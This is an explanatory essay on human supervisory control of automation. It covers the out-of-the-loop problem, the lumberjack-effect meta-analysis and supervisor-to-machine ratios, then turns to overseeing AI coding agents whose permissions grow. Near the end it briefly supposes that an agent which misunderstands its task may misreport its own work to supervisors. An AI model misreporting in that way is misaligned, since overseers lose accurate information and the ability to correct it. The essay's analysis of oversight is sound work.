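An operator who moves the valve by hand tests their process model with every adjustment, because they see whether the level responds as expected. A supervisor who reads summaries can check their model only against what the summaries include. As a result, supervisors can lose awareness of the process and the skill to control it manually, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

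Deciding how much a summary should contain is hard. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. Military users found that the detailed display created too much work, while the graphical one left out details they needed to understand the problem fully.

The same chapter describes a case in which operators got almost all their information about a target from the system they were supposed to check. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In automatic mode, a Patriot operator had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. Nearby Patriot batteries could make false targets appear on the screen, and 15 seconds was too short to check a target by other means.

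More reliable automation can make this dependence worse. In their framework for nuclear plants, *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015) concluded that the more reliable automation is, the less likely an operator is to recognise its failures. A heavy workload adds to the problem, while a display that makes the automation easy to monitor can reduce it. Designers would not make a controller less reliable to keep its operator alert, so they have to compensate in other ways.

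### More automation and worse recovery

In a 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given stage of the task or also took over later stages, so one that recommended an action ranked above one that only analysed data.

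The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1:

| As the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
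| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.51 would mean that the more automated condition did better in about three out of four comparisons, and a correlation of −0.34 would mean that it did worse in about two out of three. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so a designer cannot use them to predict how many seconds or errors an extra degree of automation will add.

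The findings on awareness and workload are weaker. Five studies found that awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The average fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that spanned this change, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, though the second figure appears to rest on only two of the six. The researchers suggested that choosing an action helps people stay aware of the situation, so designers who worry about recovery should leave people some part in decisions. They found no middle degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

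### A test with nuclear operators

Most of those experiments used students and simple tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Eight crews carried out test procedures on a pressure relief system, with four degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve stuck open in each scenario.

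The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which contradicts the lumberjack effect. Automation had no detectable effect on their workload or on how well they handled the stuck valve.

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, objected that the valve had failed but the procedure system had not. A procedure system that still works might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. Its awareness questionnaire asked which plant measurements were important, not what their current values were, so a crew could score well without knowing whether a valve was open. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

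Eight crews are also too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Even if seven of the eight had done worse with the most automation than with the least, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each crew met a stuck valve four times, so after the first, the crew was probably expecting another.

Jamieson and Skraaning later replied that no measure of situation awareness has been validated well enough for process control. That is a fair defence of their choice of questionnaire, but it also makes their finding of better awareness less certain.

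The two sides tested different kinds of failure. Supervisors often face a fault in the process while the automation is still working. The nuclear experiment suggests that more automation need not hurt them in that situation, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails. The meta-analysis is still the best experimental evidence on that question. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether the lumberjack effect applies in real, complex workplaces.

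### Brief returns to manual control

Handing the task back to a supervisor from time to time can keep them in practice. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then took over the engine task for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than before.

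Another way is to leave the person one part of the task permanently. In the experiment *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots working this way responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation, and tracked more accurately than when they did everything by hand.

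Cummings and colleagues mention switching automation off for a set period every hour, but do not report testing that schedule. The 1996 study found a benefit within a single experiment, but it does not show how often someone who supervises a plant for years would need to practise. People also make mistakes during manual periods that the automation would have avoided. Where those mistakes could be dangerous, operators should practise in a simulator.

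### One supervisor for many machines

Higher autonomy also makes it possible for one person to supervise several machines. Let *N* be the neglect time, which is how long a machine can run safely without attention, and *I* the interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to help it. While one machine runs alone, the supervisor can help *N*/*I* others. Adding the first machine gives a maximum of about

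*N*/*I* + 1.

If *N* is nine minutes and *I* is one minute, the maximum is ten machines. The supervisor helps the first machine in minute 1, the second in minute 2, and so on until the tenth in minute 10, just before the first needs help again. This schedule leaves the supervisor no break, and it works only if no two machines ever need help at the same time.

The table below compares that schedule with two less convenient patterns. The middle column assumes that running and helping times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of nine minutes and one minute:

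| Machines | Average wait if they take turns | Average wait if requests come at random | Longest wait if all need help at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 13 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 5 | None | 31 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 | None | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

Suppose each machine can safely wait two minutes for help to start. If all ten need help at once, the supervisor can start on one immediately, another after one minute and a third after two. The other seven have to protect themselves. When an emergency affects every machine, the number of machines one person can help therefore depends on how long they can wait, not on their neglect time.

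If engineers raise the neglect time to 99 minutes, the formula gives 100 machines, but the supervisor can still reach only three in time when all of them need help at once. The interaction time may also grow, because the remaining problems are harder and the supervisor has to work out what the machine has been doing. If each problem takes five minutes, the formula gives about 21 machines, and the supervisor can reach only one in time when all of them need help at once.

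Operators in experiments also reach limits under ordinary conditions. Cummings and colleagues report that operators in a simulation performed significantly worse with 16 retargetable Tomahawk missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast paces. They note a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft in air traffic control studies. The number depends on the task, so 16 is not a general limit.

Robotaxis have already had problems with simultaneous requests. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can send questions about a confusing scene to a remote worker. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they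 waited for answers.

Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and said it would adapt them to its larger fleet and give the cars information about power cuts. This is a better remedy than hiring enough people for the busiest hour of the year, because the requests had a common cause and one message to the whole fleet could replace hundreds of separate answers. Remote centres that supervise several ships need similar plans, because fog or a loss of satellite positioning can affect every ship in an area at once.

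### AI agents whose permissions grow

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by editing files, running programs or sending messages. Its user can often raise its autonomy in the middle of a task by changing a setting, without an engineer redesigning the system or anyone checking whether the user is ready for the change.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that is left to the user:

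| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only if it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can read its logs or switch it off |

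These levels have some of the faults that critics find in older scales, but they make clear what a person must be ready to do. They also reveal problems at the top of the scale. An approver may lose interest and give what Feng and colleagues call "meaningless approvals". An observer who uses the off switch may be left with a half-finished job and no way to redirect the agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for agents that organisations build for themselves, and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

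Agents' abilities are growing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of models' time horizons by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

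A 27-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 27 hours, so it doesn't show that anyone can safely leave the agent alone for that long. If the agent's chance of failing were the same for each hour of human work in a task, its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person 23 minutes or less. Real failures may not follow this pattern. Neglect time depends on how often an agent causes damage rather than how often it finishes, and many failures are harmless.

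Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can choose to approve everything automatically.

| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
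| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest runs (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, and long ones are rare. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined. Some of the limits on autonomy came from the agent, which stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

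A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each message set off around ten actions by the agent. This resembles supervisory control, and it means most users know the plan much better than the changes that carried it out.

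### Better supervision or habituation?

Anthropic interprets its figures as evidence that users change their strategy with experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action.

Approving every action can become a habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests and that people stop paying close attention over time. But the acceptance rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

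The interruption rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 turns, 20 of which include a harmful action, and an experienced user interrupts 90 turns. The user is supervising well if the interruptions stop 15 of the 20 harmful actions, but stopping only two is about what they would achieve by interrupting at random. Anthropic's data would show the same 9% interruption rate in either case.

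Some interruptions have little to do with safety. Users stopped the agent to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, hung or did too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Both averages could rise even if the people who approve everything automatically rarely interrupt, as long as other experienced users interrupt more.

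Better data would show how many of the harmful actions each user stopped in time. Researchers could plant errors in a safe copy of a project and compare users who approve each action with users who monitor and interrupt. They could follow the same people for months on tasks of similar difficulty, to separate growing skill from habit. They would also need to record when each interruption came, because stopping an agent does not help once it has deleted the only copy of a file. Timing matters most for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimated made up only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public platform.

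Until such data exist, it seems reasonable to require fewer approvals for work that people can test and undo, such as most code. A user who has to approve hundreds of harmless edits will probably pay less attention to the dangerous one. A separate approval is still worth the delay for irreversible actions, and users should take these requests more seriously if they are rare.

### Raising autonomy in steps

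The meta-analysis gives a reason to raise autonomy one function at a time, since giving a machine the choice of action seems to cost more than giving it the analysis. For a coding agent, a team might proceed like this:

| New permission | What the team still decides | What the team sees |
|---|---|---|
| Read code and run tests | Every change | Test results and proposed changes |
| Edit a separate copy of the code | Whether to accept the edits | A summary, the edits themselves and any failed tests |
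| Accept routine edits | Which edits count as routine, and all others | Exceptions, plus a random sample of accepted edits |
| Release changes to users | Anything the team cannot quickly undo | Independent measurements of errors and service quality |

Each increase in autonomy needs more evidence than a week of good performance. If an agent completes 50 independent tasks without harm, its true rate of harm could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Three hundred harmless tasks would lower that limit to about 1%. These limits apply only to similar tasks and the same version of the agent, so a team that installs a new model should not assume that the old model's permissions are appropriate for it.

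When a permission changes, the team should restate what the agent may now do, what it still may not do, and when it will stop and ask. A supervisor can't work these out from the description "more autonomous". The permission should also expire or come up for review after a set time, because a user who widened it for one urgent job may forget to narrow it again.

The reports have to change too, because a supervisor who no longer approves each edit loses the information that came from reading it. The new reports should include what the supervisor still needs to know, such as departures from the plan, skipped tests and irreversible actions. Some of this information should come from outside the agent. An agent that misunderstands the task may also misreport it, and a supervisor who relied only on its reports would be in much the same position as the Patriot operators.

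The team then has to check whether the supervisor's model of the agent is still accurate. It can ask the supervisor to predict what the agent will do if a test fails or if it finds a password in a file, and compare the answers with the agent's behaviour. Knowledge of the work also matters. Among the sessions that ran into trouble in Anthropic's later study, those led by experts ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for those led by novices. A language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings may not be fully independent. Even so, the gap suggests that teams should not choose a supervisor who knows less about the work on the grounds that a more autonomous agent needs less help.

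Finally, people need a practised way to take over from the system. With a coding agent, they must be able to withdraw its permissions in the middle of a task, find out what it has changed, restore a working version and finish the job without it. The team should rehearse this at intervals, with a real task and a time limit. If restoring a service takes a day and customers can do without it for only an hour, the team should not let the agent release changes until people can restore the service faster.
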